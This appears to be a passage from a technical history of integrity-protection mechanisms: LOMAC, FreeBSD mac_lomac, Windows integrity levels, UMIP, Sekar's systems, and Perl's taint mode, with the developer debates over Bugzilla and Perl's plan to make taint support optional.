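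The fourth exception, `lup`, is an endorsement tool that Fraser wrote for LOMAC. A browser that downloads a software update is low, and so is the file it saves. An administrator uses `lup` to copy the file into the high part of the system. An ordinary copying program couldn't do this, because it would drop to low after reading the file. Fraser assumed that the administrator would inspect the file first, but `lup` only makes the copy and writes a log entry. An attacker could replace a system program with malicious code by corrupting `lup` or by persuading an administrator to copy a Trojan horse with it.

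### What users noticed

Nobody had formally studied LOMAC's usability when Fraser published his paper. His evidence that it was usable was an anecdote about the chief scientist of NAI Labs, who ran LOMAC on a Linux workstation to test it in normal use. In late January 2001 the chief scientist had to turn it off while Fraser fixed a serious bug. Fraser reinstalled it on the evening of 31 January and forgot to tell anyone. The chief scientist didn't notice for 11 days, until Fraser mentioned it in conversation.

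This is weak evidence because it concerns one person who, as Fraser admitted, used the workstation only lightly during those days. An expert might notice a fault a beginner would miss, but might also have habits that avoid trouble. The story does show that LOMAC could run on a working machine without constantly getting in the way, which Biba had doubted for general-purpose programming.

LOMAC achieved this largely by keeping ordinary users at the lowest integrity level. Their processes drop to that level at login and their files are already there, so the processes can't be demoted further and never run into self-revocation. But LOMAC also doesn't protect those files. A malicious program that a user downloads can't modify `/etc`, but it can overwrite everything the user has written.

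Fraser had tried to protect more with early versions of LOMAC, which could have additional levels. One three-level configuration worked well on a machine with two network connections. It put system files and processes at the top, the internal network and most users' processes and files in the middle, and the external network and the remaining servers at the bottom. Some user files also had to be at the bottom so that email programs and web browsers could modify them.

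Users then had to keep track of levels themselves. A text editor that opened a bottom-level file dropped to the bottom level and could no longer save middle-level files, so users had to run a separate editor for each level and choose the right one every time. Fraser left the extra levels out of the 2001 version because they conflicted with his aim of keeping LOMAC largely invisible.

### The cost in speed

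Fraser compared Linux with and without LOMAC 1.1.0 on several benchmarks. Building the Linux kernel took an average of 278.05 seconds with LOMAC and 269.61 seconds without it, a slowdown of 3.1%. Tests of single operations showed larger differences:

| Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Building the Linux kernel | 3.1% |
| Web server throughput | 0.3% |
| Copying files in 4,096-byte pieces | 2.8% |
| Copying files in 256-byte pieces | 9.5% |
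| Running eight shell scripts at once | 10.5% |
| Sending data through a pipe | 11.0% |
| Switching between processes that share a pipe | 16.4% |
| Replacing a running program with another | 16.4% |

LOMAC's effect on the web server was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Copying in small pieces was slower because it takes more system calls, and LOMAC checks each one. Much of the delay in starting programs came from looking up file levels. LOMAC searched its rules one by one, so a short path such as `/bin` needed 25 comparisons, and it repeated the search even for files whose level it already had in memory. Fraser hadn't yet optimised the code and expected to reduce the overhead. The trouble with pipes probably mattered more to someone deciding whether to install LOMAC than a kernel build that took eight seconds longer.

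### Ways around LOMAC

The most serious gap Fraser admitted concerned memory mapping, which makes a file's contents appear in a program's memory. The program can then change the file by writing to that memory, without a system call for each change. LOMAC checked writes when a program called the kernel's write functions, not when it opened an existing file. A hijacked low-integrity server running as root could therefore open a system file, map it and alter it. Fraser suggested checking access when a program creates the mapping, then revoking dangerous mappings when the program is demoted. LOMAC also lacked sufficient controls for shared memory, message queues and semaphores, which are other ways for processes to communicate.

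Earlier versions contained a race between checking a path and using it. The wrapper copied the path from the program's memory and checked the copy. If the check succeeded, the wrapper called the original kernel function, which copied the path from the program's memory a second time. A program could submit a permitted path and replace it with a forbidden one between the two copies. Fraser fixed this by giving the kernel function the copy that LOMAC had checked. The kernel normally rejects a path that isn't in the program's own memory, so the wrapper had to switch off that safety check during the call and perform it separately.

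Temporary files caused trouble because LOMAC treated everything in `/tmp` as low. A compiler often writes intermediate results there and reads them back. If root ran the compiler at the high level, reading its own temporary file would demote the compiler, which could then no longer save the finished program in a high directory. Fraser reported that neither the compiler `gcc` nor the editor `emacs` could run at the high level for this reason. He considered giving each level its own hidden version of `/tmp`, but users might then wonder why a program couldn't find a file that was there. Temporary files could instead take the level of the process that created them, but then LOMAC could no longer determine every file's level from its path.

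LOMAC also didn't protect low programs from one another. A hijacked web server couldn't install a back door in the high part of the system, but LOMAC wouldn't stop it from deleting users' files or shutting down a low mail server. Two levels can't separate the web server from the mail server, because both have to be low. Fraser mentioned a proposal by the security researcher Steven Lipner to add divisions within a level, much like Biba's compartments, but hadn't yet explored it.

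### FreeBSD's mac_lomac

Two versions of LOMAC followed on FreeBSD. The first, like the Linux module, used path-based rules, and FreeBSD's manual warned that it had not been widely tested. The second, `mac_lomac`, uses a general framework for security modules from the TrustedBSD project. Its manual page, *mac_lomac*, dates the module to FreeBSD 5.0 and credits Network Associates' laboratories, which developed it with US military research funding.

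The FreeBSD module replaces LOMAC's two levels with grades from 0 to 65535, where a higher number means more integrity. It also has a special label, "equal", which exempts a process or file from the rules. A process has a current grade and a range of grades that it may move between. For example, `10(2-10)` means that the process is at grade 10 and may choose any grade from 2 to 10. Two comparisons then determine what happens:

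```
a write succeeds if   top of the process's range >= the object's grade
a read demotes if     the process's current grade > the object's grade
```

A demotion lowers the process's current grade and the top of its range to the object's grade, and lowers the bottom too if necessary, so the process can't move back up. If a process instead moves to a lower grade within its range, the top stays where it was and the process can return.

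Files and directories can also have a second, auxiliary grade. On a directory, it sets the grade of files created inside. *mac lomac*, a section of the FreeBSD handbook, labels a user's home directory `lomac/high[low]`. The directory is high and new files in it are low, which is how the path rules on Linux treated `/home`.

An auxiliary grade on a program file sets the grade at which the program starts, provided that it falls within the process's range. Suppose a process labelled `10(2-10)` runs a program labelled `10[2]`. Its current grade becomes 2, but the top of its range is still 10. If it reads a grade 5 file, it isn't demoted, because 2 is not greater than 5. It can then write to a grade 10 file, because the top of its range is 10, so under these rules data from grade 5 can reach grade 10. This gives the program a more limited exemption than the one LOMAC gave `sshd`, because if it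 reads a grade 1 file, it drops to grade 1 and can't write to anything higher. Fraser had suggested in 2001 that programs trusted over only part of the range might be useful.

FreeBSD also addressed the gap with mapped files. When a process drops to a lower integrity level, the kernel may revoke its shared memory mappings, depending on four settings. An older revision of FreeBSD's *mac_lomac.c* turns the main revocation setting on by default and lets an administrator name network interfaces for the module to trust. Revoking access this way is hard in general. In Zohar's *Re* (2007), an exchange about a later Linux module called SLIM, the module's developers explained that they attempted it only in certain simple cases.

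FreeBSD still ships `mac_lomac`, but an administrator has to choose to load it. The manual for release 15.0 describes how to compile the module into the kernel or load it at startup, and according to FreeBSD, the default kernel already includes the framework the module needs. In a message quoted on a NetBSD mailing list (Bellovin, 2006, *Re*), the FreeBSD developer Robert Watson wrote that, in theory, falling levels need less configuration, but that people considered `mac_lomac` "quite experimental".

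## Windows integrity levels and later attempts to make demotion usable

Microsoft considered falling integrity levels for Windows Vista, which reached consumers in 2007, but decided against them. *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?*, Microsoft's technical reference for the feature it built instead, explains why. A program that starts at a high level may already have many high files open when it opens a low one. Closing the high files would significantly change the program's behaviour, but leaving them open would let other low programs tamper with the demoted program and exploit its access. *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Anderson's *Security Engineering*, describes this as a general limit of modern operating systems, which have no complete way to take back access in the middle of a task, so applications have to cope with losing it.

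### Fixed levels in Windows

Windows gives every process and every protected object an integrity level. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* lists four: low, medium, high and system. An ordinary user's programs run at medium, and programs started with administrator rights run at high. The default rule, called NO_WRITE_UP, stops a process from modifying an object above its level. Windows checks integrity before it checks an object's access list, so a low-integrity program can't write to a medium-integrity file even if the list allows it.

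Most people never notice the rule. According to Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*, almost all programs run at medium, even for an administrator, and the rule doesn't stop them from using objects at the same level. Unlabelled objects count as medium. The levels matter mostly for programs that Windows runs at low, such as Internet Explorer in Vista. A browser normally has all of its user's permissions, so an attacker who hijacks it can change any file the user can. *Multilevel Security* explains that a hijacked browser running at low should be unable to change system files or anything else above its level.

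Windows can also start a program at low integrity because of where its file came from. Microsoft's blog post *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista* describes an email attachment that gets a low label because it arrived from the internet. If the user runs the attachment, its process starts at low integrity and can't alter the user's documents, though it can still read them. Microsoft didn't want rigid barriers between one user's programs, because people expect to share information between them, for example by copying and pasting.

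The blog post calls the mechanism "a form of the Biba model". Microsoft's technical reference lists similarities, such as the ordered levels, but states that Vista "does not try to implement any of the models". It also explains how Windows differs from two of Biba's policies. Strict integrity forbids a process to read anything below its own level, while the low-water mark policy allows the read but demotes the process. Windows allows the read and leaves the process's level unchanged.

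Windows integrity levels resemble Biba's ring policy, which has fixed levels, allows unrestricted reading and forbids writing up. Microsoft's comparison doesn't mention that policy. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Resources* cites both Biba's report and Fraser's LOMAC, which shows that Microsoft knew the earlier work, but the resemblance doesn't establish that Windows took its rules from the ring policy.

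### A trusted program and a malicious file

The ring policy relies on every program to process its input correctly, according to slides from Purdue University. Suppose the user opens the email attachment, a document, in a word processor running at medium. Windows allows the read and leaves the word processor at medium. If the document exploits a bug in the word processor, the attacker's code also runs at medium and can change everything the user has written. The integrity rule wouldn't protect the system files, because they are also at medium. They are safe only because their access lists allow only Windows' trusted installer to change them.

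Microsoft acknowledges that many such attacks exist. Its design assumes that programs handling untrusted data run at a lower integrity level, or that something checks the data before use, but Windows enforces neither. Under the low-water mark, the word processor would have dropped to low integrity when it opened the attachment, and the attacker's code would have been confined to that level too.

An attacker who controls a low-integrity program can try to escape by attacking a higher-integrity program and getting it to run the attacker's code. Microsoft warns that integrity levels are not meant to be a sandbox and can't isolate programs completely, because Windows programs interact in so many ways. *Getting out of Jail* (2007), which examines escapes from Internet Explorer's low-integrity Protected Mode, describes integrity levels as sound in theory but sees a great possibility of errors in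 practice.

### Exceptions for particular programs

Li and colleagues kept demotion and tried to make it tolerable. Their Linux system, UMIP (Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection), has two integrity levels and borrows from Biba and LOMAC. A high-integrity process drops to low when it receives network traffic from another machine, receives free-form data from a low-integrity process (for example, through a pipe), or reads or runs a file that may be contaminated.

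UMIP treats a file as contaminated if every user on the machine may write to it, or if a low process has already written to it. It checks the first condition using the permissions that UNIX stores with each file, so nobody has to label files by hand. It records the second by setting the sticky bit, a permission bit that Linux no longer needs for regular files. A file can therefore be both protected and contaminated. Most low processes can't write to the system log, for instance, but a high process that reads the log normally drops to low. To endorse a contaminated file, a user has to clear the bit by running a special utility from a high process.

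These rules alone would have stopped many existing programs from working, so Li and colleagues added four kinds of exception. Their sample policy for a server covers 17 programs:

| Exception | Effect | Programs in the sample policy |
|---|---|---|
| Remote administration point | Stays high after receiving network traffic | `sshd` and the software updater `yum` |
| Local service point | Stays high after receiving data from a low local process | None |
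| File processing program | Stays high after reading a contaminated file | The editor `vim` and the file-display program `cat` |
| Special privileges | Drops to low but keeps access to listed files or system functions | 13 programs, including the web, mail and FTP servers |

The first three exceptions are narrower than LOMAC's trusted status because each covers a single cause of demotion. For example, `sshd` keeps its high integrity level when it receives network traffic, but loses it if it reads a contaminated file.

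UMIP also limits the special privileges. An FTP server needs to read the protected password file to check logins, so UMIP lets it do so even at low integrity. An attacker who injects code into the server can read the file too, but intruders usually start a shell, and the shell doesn't inherit the server's exception. A low-integrity process also can't gain these privileges by starting a program that has them, unless the policy explicitly links the two programs. The sample policy has one such link, which lets the mail server start a program that delivers messages to users' mailboxes.

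UMIP can also protect ordinary users' files, which LOMAC left exposed. By default, a low process can't write to a user's file unless everyone on the machine can. A browser would have trouble saving downloads under this rule, so a user can set aside a directory for files from the network. So that some users never have to notice UMIP, an administrator can let their low processes write anywhere in their home directories. A hijacked browser could then alter those files, but UMIP would mark them as contaminated.

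Li and colleagues ran a server for their research group under the sample policy for a few months and reported that it worked. They also simulated a break-in by giving an attacker a root shell over the network. From that shell, they tried to email the password file to an outsider, alter a user's web pages, and install two rootkits, which are tools for hiding an intruder and keeping a way back in. UMIP blocked every attempt. With UMIP off, they installed both rootkits and sent out the password file. To check that a blocked rootkit had changed nothing, they used a separate, clean operating system to compare every file on the disk before and after the attack.

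The slowdown was small overall. One set of benchmarks ran 3% slower, although in another set single reads slowed by 18% and single writes by 16%.

Every attack came through a program with no exception, so the attacks tested only the default rule. An attack on `sshd` or `yum` would have been a harder test, because both stay at high integrity while they receive data from the network. The evidence on usability comes from the system's designers, who could presumably fix the policy when something broke.

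### Refusing to open the file

UMIP's exceptions make demotion less common, but a program without an exception can still lose access partway through its work. R. Sekar's group at Stony Brook University worked on this problem and on the wider difficulty of using information-flow rules on ordinary computers. In *Practical proactive integrity preservation*, Sun, Sekar and colleagues (2008) noted that a strict policy can break existing applications and requires someone to label hundreds of thousands of objects. They separated the labels from the access rules, which let them automate much of the policy writing.

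Sze and colleagues then dealt with self-revocation in 2014. Their system keeps track of which demotions would cost a process access to something it is already using. Suppose a high process is halfway through writing a high file:

1. The process asks to open a low file.
2. The system works out that reading the low file would demote the process and cut off its access to the high file.
3. It refuses to open the low file. The process stays high and can finish writing.

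If the process would lose nothing by being demoted, the system opens the low file and demotes it, as Biba's low-water mark policy would. Strict integrity would block the open in both cases. The group's Secure Systems Lab objects to strict integrity because it blocks safe operations and requires someone to choose the right level for each program in advance.

This helps because most applications cope better with a failed open than with a failed write. Under LOMAC, the command `ps auxw > /root/list` left root with an empty file. The 2014 rule would instead stop `ps` from opening the low parts of `/proc`. The program could then report the error and list what it could still read, but root wouldn't get the full list.

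The rule also makes deliberate interference harder. An attacker can no longer leave the route table half written by getting Biba's logistics program to open a low file during an update, because that attempt to open the file will fail. But if the program opens the low file before the route table, it drops to low and can't start the update.

Sze and colleagues reported that their system slowed programs by a few percent and was compatible with existing applications. Their laboratory released it as a Linux module and tested it on Ubuntu 13.10 and 14.04. They also argued that the policy combines functionality and compatibility optimally. Even an optimal policy of this kind can't help with a job whose purpose is to put low-integrity data into a high-integrity file.

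The group also built a system for Windows called Spif, described in *Provenance-based integrity protection for windows* (Sze and Sekar, 2015). Spif tracks where code and data come from and stops any process influenced by untrusted code or data from modifying important system resources. This addresses the case that Microsoft left open, in which a trusted program reads a malicious document. An earlier system, described in *A portable user-level approach for system-wide integrity protection* (Sze and Sekar, 2013), required no kernel changes and likewise confined both harmless and untrusted programs. Sze and Sekar reported that most applications still worked normally because the sandboxes imposed few restrictions.

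### What remains of Biba's guarantee

Biba's proof that low data can't reach a higher object relies on a successful read bringing the reader down to the level of what it read, and on a successful write never going up. The 2014 rule preserves both properties because it only replaces some demotions with refusals, so the guarantee still holds for every program that obeys the rule.

Every exception in UMIP breaks Biba's guarantee that low data can't reach important files, but some exceptions do more damage than others. The system logger, for example, runs at low but has permission to write to the protected log, so low data gets into it. UMIP marks the log as contaminated, though, so a program that reads it later still drops to low. In LOMAC, the trusted logger removed the taint.

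UMIP loses the contamination mark when data passes through `vim` or `cat`. Suppose root runs `cat download > /etc/settings`, where `download` is a contaminated file. `cat` stays high after reading it, so UMIP allows the write and leaves the result unmarked. The command has the same effect as the endorsement utility, but root may not realise that it raises the trust given to the data. A text file that exploits a bug in `vim` could also give the attacker a high process. Windows has the same problem with every program above low, but in UMIP it is limited to the programs on its list.

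Another way to reduce demotions is to count fewer kinds of contact as contamination. *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) describes an operating-system policy in which the mark on a process is called "taint". It also compares the policy's rules with one of Biba's low-water-mark policies, which documents the link between the two vocabularies. The rules it matches to Biba's condition on reading cover network connections, other processes and executable files. When a tainted process writes to an ordinary data file, the file gets no mark. The paper's justification is that tainted processes can't write to important files, but a malicious document in an ordinary file can still exploit a bug in a trusted program that opens it.

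Li and colleagues acknowledged how much UMIP depended on its list. UMIP treats programs as black boxes, and they wrote that "the trust on them is not justified". They described another method, CW-Lite, as complementary. CW-Lite requires someone to mark where each trusted program's source code filters untrusted input. An analysis then checks that low-integrity data passes through a filter before it reaches a high-integrity file, which can reveal mistakes in both the policy and the program.

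## Perl's taint mode and its decline

Perl's taint mode marks individual values as untrusted. The interpreter can track these values because it carries out every step of the program, while an operating system can record which files a program reads but can't follow the data once it is in memory. Programmers adopted taint mode in the early years of the web, but many have since stopped using it. Ruby copied the idea and later removed it.

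Taint mode began as protection for setuid programs. These run with their owner's permissions, often root's, no matter who starts them, so a user may be able to use a crafted argument to make the program do something the user couldn't do directly. According to Perl's security manual, *perlsec*, Perl turns on taint mode automatically when a process has different real and effective user or group IDs, as a setuid script does. Programmers can also turn it on with the `-T` option, which the manual strongly suggests for servers and for CGI scripts, which a web server runs to answer a visitor's request. Once on, taint mode stays on until the script ends. The manual doesn't cite Biba, so his policy and Perl's are related only by resemblance.

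### What Perl marks and what it blocks

The manual's basic rule is that data from outside a program may not affect anything else outside it, at least not by accident. The sources are command-line arguments, environment variables, locale settings, all file input, and the results of some system calls, such as the names in a directory. The sinks are commands that start a shell and operations that change files, directories or processes. If tainted data reaches a sink, the script stops with a fatal error.

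Perl marks taint separately on each scalar (a single string or number), so a list can contain both tainted and clean elements. SEI, a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in its Perl coding rules that the mark follows the value, not the variable. A variable that held tainted text becomes clean when the script assigns a constant to it.

LOMAC demoted a web server as soon as it read its first request. A Perl script in taint mode can read a request and still delete a file, if the file's name comes from the script itself. Reading alone never reduces the script's access, so taint mode avoids self-revocation.

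Perl also doesn't need labels on files, because it taints all file input. If a script saves tainted text and reads it back, the text is tainted again. The drawback is that a script's own configuration file counts as untrusted too.

### A web form and a shell command

The following script lets a visitor to a web page look up an internet host with the standard command `host`:

```
1  #!/usr/bin/perl -T
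2  use CGI qw(:standard);
3  $ENV{'PATH'} = '/bin:/usr/bin';
4  delete @ENV{'IFS', 'CDPATH', 'ENV', 'BASH_ENV'};
5  print header('text/plain');
6  my $name = param('name');
7  my $command = "host $name";
8  system $command;
```

Line 1 turns on taint mode, and line 2 loads a library that reads web forms. Lines 3 and 4 clean up the environment. `PATH` lists the directories in which the system looks for commands, and line 3 replaces it with a constant because an attacker who controlled it could substitute a fake `host`. Line 4 deletes four variables that can change how some shells behave. Without line 3, Perl would stop at line 8 with an error about an insecure `PATH`, even if the script gave the full location of `host`, because `host` might itself run another program.

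Line 5 starts the reply to the browser. Line 6 puts the visitor's text into `$name`, so `$name` is tainted. Line 7 joins that text to a constant to form `$command`, which is tainted too. Line 8 would pass `$command` to a shell, but Perl stops the script first and reports an "Insecure dependency in system" error.

A visitor might have typed `example.com; cat /etc/passwd`. A shell treats the semicolon as a break between commands, so without taint mode it would have looked up the host and then displayed the list of user accounts. Taint mode stops the script in this case, but also when a visitor types plain `example.com`, because the mark records only where the text came from.

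To make the script work, the programmer has to check the name and remove the mark:

```
7   if ($name =~ /^(\w[\w.-]*)$/) {
8       $name = $1;
9   } else {
10      die "Bad host name";
11  }
12  my $command = "host $name";
13  system $command;
```

Line 7 compares the name with a regular expression, a pattern for text. This one requires the name to start with a letter, digit or underscore and to contain only those characters, dots and hyphens. The parentheses capture the matching text, which Perl stores in `$1`. Captured text carries no mark. Line 8 copies it into `$name`, so `$command` is clean and line 13 runs. The name with the semicolon doesn't match, so the script stops at line 10.

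### A pattern that accepts everything

Capture by a regular expression is Perl's form of endorsement. The manual's explanation is that a programmer who uses captured text presumably knew what the pattern was for. Perl doesn't examine the pattern, so this version also removes the mark:

```
$name =~ /^(.*)$/s;
$name = $1;
```

The pattern matches any text, including the semicolon and the second command. Perl then runs both commands. The manual says that such a pattern is insecure and that Perl doesn't check for it. The manual advises programmers to list the characters they will accept, since a list of forbidden ones is likely to miss something.

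Even a careful pattern is safe only for a particular use. A pattern for surnames has to accept the apostrophe in O'Brien, but Perl then treats the matched name as untainted in shell commands too, where an apostrophe opens a quotation. The sample pattern in Perl's manual allows a leading hyphen, which many commands would interpret as the start of an option.

Perl keeps the mark in one case. If a script uses the computer's locale settings, those settings determine which characters count as letters. They come from outside the program, so text captured by a pattern that relies on them stays tainted.

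The manual also describes a way to avoid endorsement. A setuid script can start a child process that gives up the special permissions, performs the risky operation and passes the result back through a pipe. An attacker who misleads the child can do only what an ordinary user could already do.

Taint mode assumes an honest programmer and hostile input. According to the manual, it exists "to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought". For code from a stranger, the manual suggests the Safe module, but warns that this isn't completely secure either. A programmer can defeat taint mode with the two lines above, whereas TaintDroid had to deal with apps whose developers might be trying to evade it.

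### What the checks miss

Perl checks the name of a file that a script opens for writing, but not the text written to it, so `print` and `syswrite` accept tainted data. A script could copy a supplier's false price into the company's price file without an error, as long as the file's name was a constant. Biba would have called this indirect sabotage. When another script reads the file, the prices are tainted only if that script also runs in taint mode.

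In a web script, `print` produces the page that the visitor sees. Text from another person on that page can include code that runs in the visitor's browser, an attack called cross-site scripting. SEI gives an example in which a page uses a visitor's name in a link, in a text field and in an ordinary sentence. Each place needs a different treatment of special characters, and a single taint mark can't record which treatment a value has had. The web library handles the first two places, but the script prints the name unchanged in the third, and taint mode doesn't stop it.

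SEI therefore recommends against taint mode for scripts that interact with the web, although Perl's manual strongly suggests it for them. SEI's example shows that taint mode isn't enough for a web page, but it is still useful there, since it would have stopped the shell command in the script above. SEI's better objection is that a fatal error may itself be unacceptable on a live server. It regards taint mode mainly as a testing tool that checks only the code that runs during the test.

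Perl also lets a script open a file for reading with a tainted filename. If the script then prints the contents, a visitor can see any file the script can read.

Taint mode also doesn't track the keys of hashes, Perl's tables of keys and values. Only the values keep their marks. Kent Fredric demonstrated this in a blog post replying to the conference talk *The Perl Jam 2*, using a file of structured data from outside. Perl stopped the script when it put the file's values into a shell command, but allowed a command that used the keys, and the output included the names of the files in the current directory.

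Fredric thought it would be hard to make hash keys keep their taint marks. Perl uses hashes for its own tables of functions and variables, so an extra check on keys would slow down every program. It's also unclear whether a tainted "Hello" and a clean "Hello" should count as the same key, and existing programs may rely on hash keys to remove taint marks. He suggested marking a whole hash as tainted if it came from untrusted data, but expected that this would also slow programs down.

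A script can also choose a function or method by name while it runs, and Perl doesn't check whether the name is tainted. Someone who controls the name may be able to call a function that runs arbitrary system commands, so the programmer has to restrict which names the script accepts.

Perl ignores implicit flow as well. The manual gives this example:

```
$result = $tainted_value ? "Untainted" : "Also untainted";
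```

The tainted value determines which string `$result` holds, but Perl doesn't mark `$result` as tainted. According to the manual, marking it would make no sense because the line is equivalent to an if-else statement that assigns one of two constants. This is reasonable under Perl's threat model, because the attacker can only choose between options that the programmer wrote. But the choice may still matter, as it did for the company's `reorder` setting.

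In other cases Perl taints too much because, to save time, it treats a whole expression as tainted if any part of it is. In `$bad = ($arg, 23)`, Perl discards `$arg` and assigns 23, but `$bad` is still tainted if `$arg` was. The manual also shows a harmless command that Perl blocks because a tainted variable appears in the same expression. SEI's statement that taint mode produces no false positives is therefore too strong.

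Programmers used this over-tainting to test whether a string was tainted. If a script takes an empty substring from a tainted string and appends it to a clean one, the clean string becomes tainted even though its text doesn't change. The script can then try an operation that is forbidden on tainted data and check whether Perl raises an error.

### Bugs that dropped the mark

Every Perl function that produces a new value has to pass the mark along, and some have failed to. NVD's *CVE-2011-1487 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes four functions for changing letters to upper or lower case that returned clean text when given tainted text in several versions of Perl from 5.10 to 5.13. Case doesn't matter in host names, so a programmer might well have added `lc($name)` to the lookup script to make them uniform. On an affected version, this would have removed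 the mark, and Perl would have run a command containing the visitor's semicolon.

CVE-2015-8607 was a flaw in `canonpath`, a function that tidies file paths. Mariš (2015) reported in *CVE-2015-8607 perl-PathTools* that the function returned untainted paths even for tainted input. This matters because taint mode is supposed to stop a script from writing to a file whose name came from outside the program. Pisar (2016), in *CVE-2015-8607*, described the flaw as a regression, meaning that earlier versions had worked. The flaw was in the Unix version of the function, and Perl's developers fixed it in December 2015.

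A third flaw let an attacker get past taint protection in a child process by supplying the same environment variable twice, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-2381* (2016). The clean-up in lines 3 and 4 of the lookup script relies on the child receiving the cleaned values. Ubuntu lists the flaw's severity as high, at 7.5 out of 10.

### Bugzilla adopts taint mode

Bugzilla, Mozilla's web-based bug tracker, provides an unusually full record of what taint mode did for a large program. Bugzilla developer Bradley Baetz asked for taint mode in 2001, after several security problems in a few days. His request, *Need to enable taint mode*, covers the work until its completion in 2002.

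At first the new checks produced no errors, even when Baetz deliberately used a value from a web form in an unsafe way. A function was splitting up the incoming form data with regular expressions, and its captures removed the taint marks before the data reached any other code. Nobody had intended this function to declare the data safe. Baetz fixed the problem with a Perl setting that keeps captured text tainted.

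Perl's built-in rules don't cover database queries, so Baetz added a check that stopped Bugzilla from sending a tainted string to its database. Bugzilla then needed functions to remove taint marks deliberately. `detaint_natural` removed the mark only if the value was a whole number. `trick_taint` removed it without checking the value and was meant for data that other code had already checked.

Baetz reported that the new checks exposed several security holes during testing. The checks also broke working pages. A list of bugs failed because a column name was tainted. After Baetz fixed that, the list failed again for anyone with a saved sort order, and then for anyone who had chosen which columns to display. He discarded a dozen versions of his patch.

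One reviewer, Jake, delayed it because some calls to `trick_taint` had no explanation. He wanted a comment at each one so that a later auditor could see why the value was safe without repeating the research. Perl does not require such comments.

Data read from the database was another problem. In a part of Bugzilla that sent email, the database library marked everything it retrieved as tainted. Baetz, in *Disable DBI taint mode in processmail*, had this turned off, so text from a stranger was trusted once it had been stored and read back. He called the marking useless, because Bugzilla had to trust its own database, and the alternative was to add `trick_taint` to every query.

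### The 2015 debate and after

In July 2015, Gervase Markham told Bugzilla's developers about a proposal to turn taint mode off (*Taint mode*, 2015). He gave three reasons: it slowed Bugzilla down, kept breaking modules from other developers, and added little now that Bugzilla used placeholders and template escaping. Placeholders mark where input goes in a parameterised query, and template escaping neutralises special characters when the program builds a web page.

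Baetz and another developer, Frédéric Buclin, defended taint mode the same day. Baetz (2015) wrote that it revealed a "huge number" of security issues when he first enabled it, even though the team had already searched the code for such problems. Buclin (2015) pointed out that nobody had published a measurement for Bugzilla. The developers of Foswiki, a wiki program, had seen a 10% gain from disabling taint mode, which he thought was small enough to give up for security. He added that the checks still caught mistakes occasionally, though less often than before. Bugzilla's search code didn't use placeholders, and every release brought new code with new errors.

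Markham answered that 10% is a lot for anything. He said that DateTime::TimeZone, a module for time zones, had broken at least once because its developers didn't test it with taint mode. He also asked when a taint error had last turned out to be a real security problem. He suggested that programmers often just had to remove the mark from a number before passing it to a placeholder, even though passing it would have been safe anyway.

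None of the four messages contains a count of true and false alarms. Baetz's experience shows that taint mode can find holes that people miss in an old program full of handwritten queries, and Buclin's shows that it was still finding holes in 2015. Neither shows how many of those holes an attacker could have used.

In *Bugzilla should require taint mode at runtime*, the developer Dylan Hardison proposed that Bugzilla refuse to start without taint mode for as long as it built database queries by hand. He later gave up the plan because it would have prevented Bugzilla from running under Plack, a layer that connects Perl programs to web servers, which he wrote had "zero support" for taint mode.

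By 2019 Mozilla's own Bugzilla site ran without taint mode. Hardison explained in *Removed useless trick_taint() and untaint() calls* that the web framework Mojolicious didn't support taint mode and that modules from CPAN, the public archive of Perl software, supported it poorly. With taint mode off, the calls that removed taint marks did nothing, so he deleted them. Anyone who wanted to restore taint mode would have to find the places that needed those calls and justify each one again.

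Bugzilla had already simplified how it removed marks. For a time, `trick_taint` cleared the mark with a direct command, and Hardison described this as a bit faster in the request for that change. In another request, about Bugzilla's memory cache, he quoted the documentation of a library that neither checked nor preserved marks, so tainted data came out of the cache unmarked. He welcomed this because Bugzilla could drop its own code for removing marks from cached data.

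### Perl's developers consider removing it

Perl checks whether taint mode is on many times during a run, so even programs that don't use it pay for it. In October 2012 Steffen Mueller (2012), in *No-taint support in Perl*, proposed two flags for building a Perl without the feature:

| Build flag | Effect of `-T` | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| `NO_TAINT_SUPPORT` | The script stops with an error | Tests of many CPAN modules fail |
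| `SILENT_NO_TAINT_SUPPORT` | None | A script may run without the protection its author expected |

Mueller described the speed gain as small but measurable, while a note with the original code change called it significant. People on the mailing list suggested ways to study it properly, but he said nobody had the time or inclination. He intended both flags for experts only.

The replies were mostly about letting Perl silently ignore the `-T` flag. Ricardo Signes (2012) thought a build without taint checks might be useful, but didn't want Perl to ignore a user's request for them. Sébastien Aperghis-Tramoni (2012) valued taint mode and disliked "making a well-known option lie". Alexander Hartmaier (2012) asked who really used taint mode to increase security. He thought many people had added it to their tests because it was once considered good practice.

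Aperghis-Tramoni conceded that this might be a cargo cult, a habit people copy without knowing its purpose, but called it a good one. A scoring game for CPAN authors had encouraged them to use taint mode and other safeguards, and he believed their code had improved. The game also makes later evidence of taint mode's use harder to interpret, since authors may have put `-T` at the top of a test only for the score.

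Both flags arrived in Perl 5.18. In *Formal Request*, Chase Whitener (2019) asked Perl's developers to discourage taint mode officially and to leave it out of the default build. Taint mode had been designed for suidperl, a version of the interpreter for setuid scripts, which he said the developers had long since recognised as a bad idea. He called taint mode "a placebo for safety". On Windows it broke a standard module for handling file paths, because it restricted environment variables that the module needed. He credited it with one real benefit, keeping the current directory out of the places where Perl looks for modules, but Perl 5.26 had since made that the default for every script.

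*Making Taint support optional in Perl* (2021), a blog post on behalf of Perl's developers, set out a slower plan. The developers would first add a build option to leave taint mode out, then make that the default after at least two years, and perhaps eventually delete taint mode. According to the post, taint support slows Perl by about 10% in some scenarios, and very few people were likely to need it because programmers who care about security already do much more than taint mode does.

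Several readers disagreed. One led a group with dozens of web applications that relied on taint mode and called the plan "a horrible idea". Another used it in web applications that weren't on CPAN and wouldn't be able to upgrade Perl if taint mode were removed. A third wanted to keep at least the protection that stops setuid scripts from loading a user's own modules, which doesn't slow Perl down. Someone else suggested a separate program, `tperl`, with taint mode always on.

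In 2022, Neil Bowers formally proposed the first step in *Configure option for not including taint support*, and Perl's developers accepted the proposal. Bowers also put the overhead at roughly 10%. He wrote that, anecdotally, a very high percentage of Perl developers never used the feature, but thousands of CPAN packages had tests that began with `#!perl -T`. He thought almost none of them needed it, but if `-T` became an error, people would be unable to install a large part of CPAN. He therefore chose to have Perl silently ignore the flag, the approach Signes and Aperghis-Tramoni had objected to. He listed the security implications as "Not applicable", though he joked that this might prove wrong.

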